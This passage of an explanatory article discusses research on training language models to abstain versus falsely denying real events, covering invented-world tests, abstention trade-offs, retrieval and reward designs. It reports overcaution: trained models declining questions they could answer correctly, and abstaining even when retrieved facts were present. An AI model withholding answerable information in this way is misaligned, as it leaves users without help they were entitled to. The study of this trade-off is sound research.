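The invented world also leaves out the case that makes real gaps hard to interpret, an event that happened but received too little coverage for the model to remember. When the researchers added 542 facts, they wrote at least six articles about each event and none about the other events in their questions.

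The same method could test whether a model learns more than templates. Researchers could invent two regions with equally frequent earthquakes, write articles about 90% of the earthquakes in one region and 10% in the other, and make sure the model can recall the earthquakes covered in its training. The abstention examples would involve only other regions. Researchers could then choose a town in each region for which the articles mention no earthquakes, and ask the model how likely it is that one struck there in 2033.

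Suppose the prior probability of an earthquake was 20%. It should fall to 2.4% in the well-covered region, where h is 0.9, and to 18.4% in the other, where h is 0.1. A model that had learned only templates would treat the two regions alike. Testing the model on earthquakes that happened but had no articles would show how often it denies real but obscure events.

The researchers could separately test how the model uses dates by replacing "2037" with "two years after" an event from 2035 that the model has learned about. A model that has learned where its knowledge ends should still reply that the date is after its cutoff, while one that has only learned to react to a number might say it has no record.

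### What the training costs

Teaching a model to abstain usually makes it decline some questions it could have answered. When Zheng and colleagues increased the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50%, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by nearly 53%, while accuracy on the new facts fell by 6.2%. This trade-off is reasonable if wrong answers have serious consequences.

The drop in correct answers was larger in Park and colleagues' test with the "I don't know" prompt. The trained Qwen2.5 3B answered 51% of questions correctly when it had to answer, but 41% when it could abstain. The untrained model answered about 35% correctly either way. Some of the trained model's lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model facing a penalty of 9 should decline a question it has only an 80% chance of getting right.

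Unnecessary abstention, like the omissions in the feeling-of-knowing study, can lead to false denials. The trained 3B model gave the right answer to 31% of the questions it claimed not to know. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not had this training, the figure was 82%.

False denials of obscure events are a different problem, because the model lacks the fact. Neither Park and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured them. Changing only the preferred response from "no record" to "that never happened" would probably make them more common, since the training includes no real but poorly covered events that would discourage them.

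Abstention can also depend heavily on how developers order the training examples. Zheng and colleagues compared ways of combining their examples with general ones when teaching 150 new facts to Llama. Alternating between the two sets at every training step gave the highest accuracy on the new events, 89.5%, but the model abstained on only 2.9% of unanswerable questions. Alternating in longer blocks raised abstention to 82.9% and lowered accuracy to 77.9%.

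Whether a model admits that it doesn't know something also depends on how the question is worded. Park and colleagues measured how often a model's answer, its claim to know, and its decision whether to reply "I don't know" all agreed. Training raised the rate of agreement from 29% to 60% in Qwen2.5 3B and from 35% to 55% in the 7B model. Even after training, a model may therefore abstain in one conversation and answer the same question in another.

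### Searching instead of remembering

A search tool can fill many gaps without changing the model's weights, including recent facts such as who won a medal last month. But unless a system searches for every question, it needs a way to determine when the model's memory isn't enough. If it fails to search when it should, the model may deny a real event, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture.

Finding the right information may not be enough for a model to answer correctly either. Zheng and colleagues tested methods that retrieve facts about the invented events and add them to the prompt. With several of these methods, Llama abstained 72.5% of the time and answered 17.1% of questions correctly. The methods often failed to find the relevant facts, but Llama also abstained when the facts were present. Simpler methods that put facts directly into the prompt worked much better, so the poor results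 do not apply to retrieval in general.

Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing even when a search finds nothing useful. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore trains search agents, models that look up information before answering, with a reward for declining that is larger for harder questions. If an earlier version of the agent answered a question correctly with probability p, declining it earns 1 − p. An agent with an 80% chance of success would earn only 0.2 by declining, so it should answer, while one with a 30% chance would earn 0.7 by declining. The training also penalizes the agent for declining too many questions overall.

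This reward still doesn't distinguish "I couldn't find out" from "it didn't happen". After a search, h is the chance that the search would have found the event if it were real. A search of today's news would almost certainly find a prime minister's Olympic medal from last month, so finding nothing would justify a denial. The same search could easily miss a deputy mayor's medal that only one local paper reported, so the model should abstain if it finds nothing.
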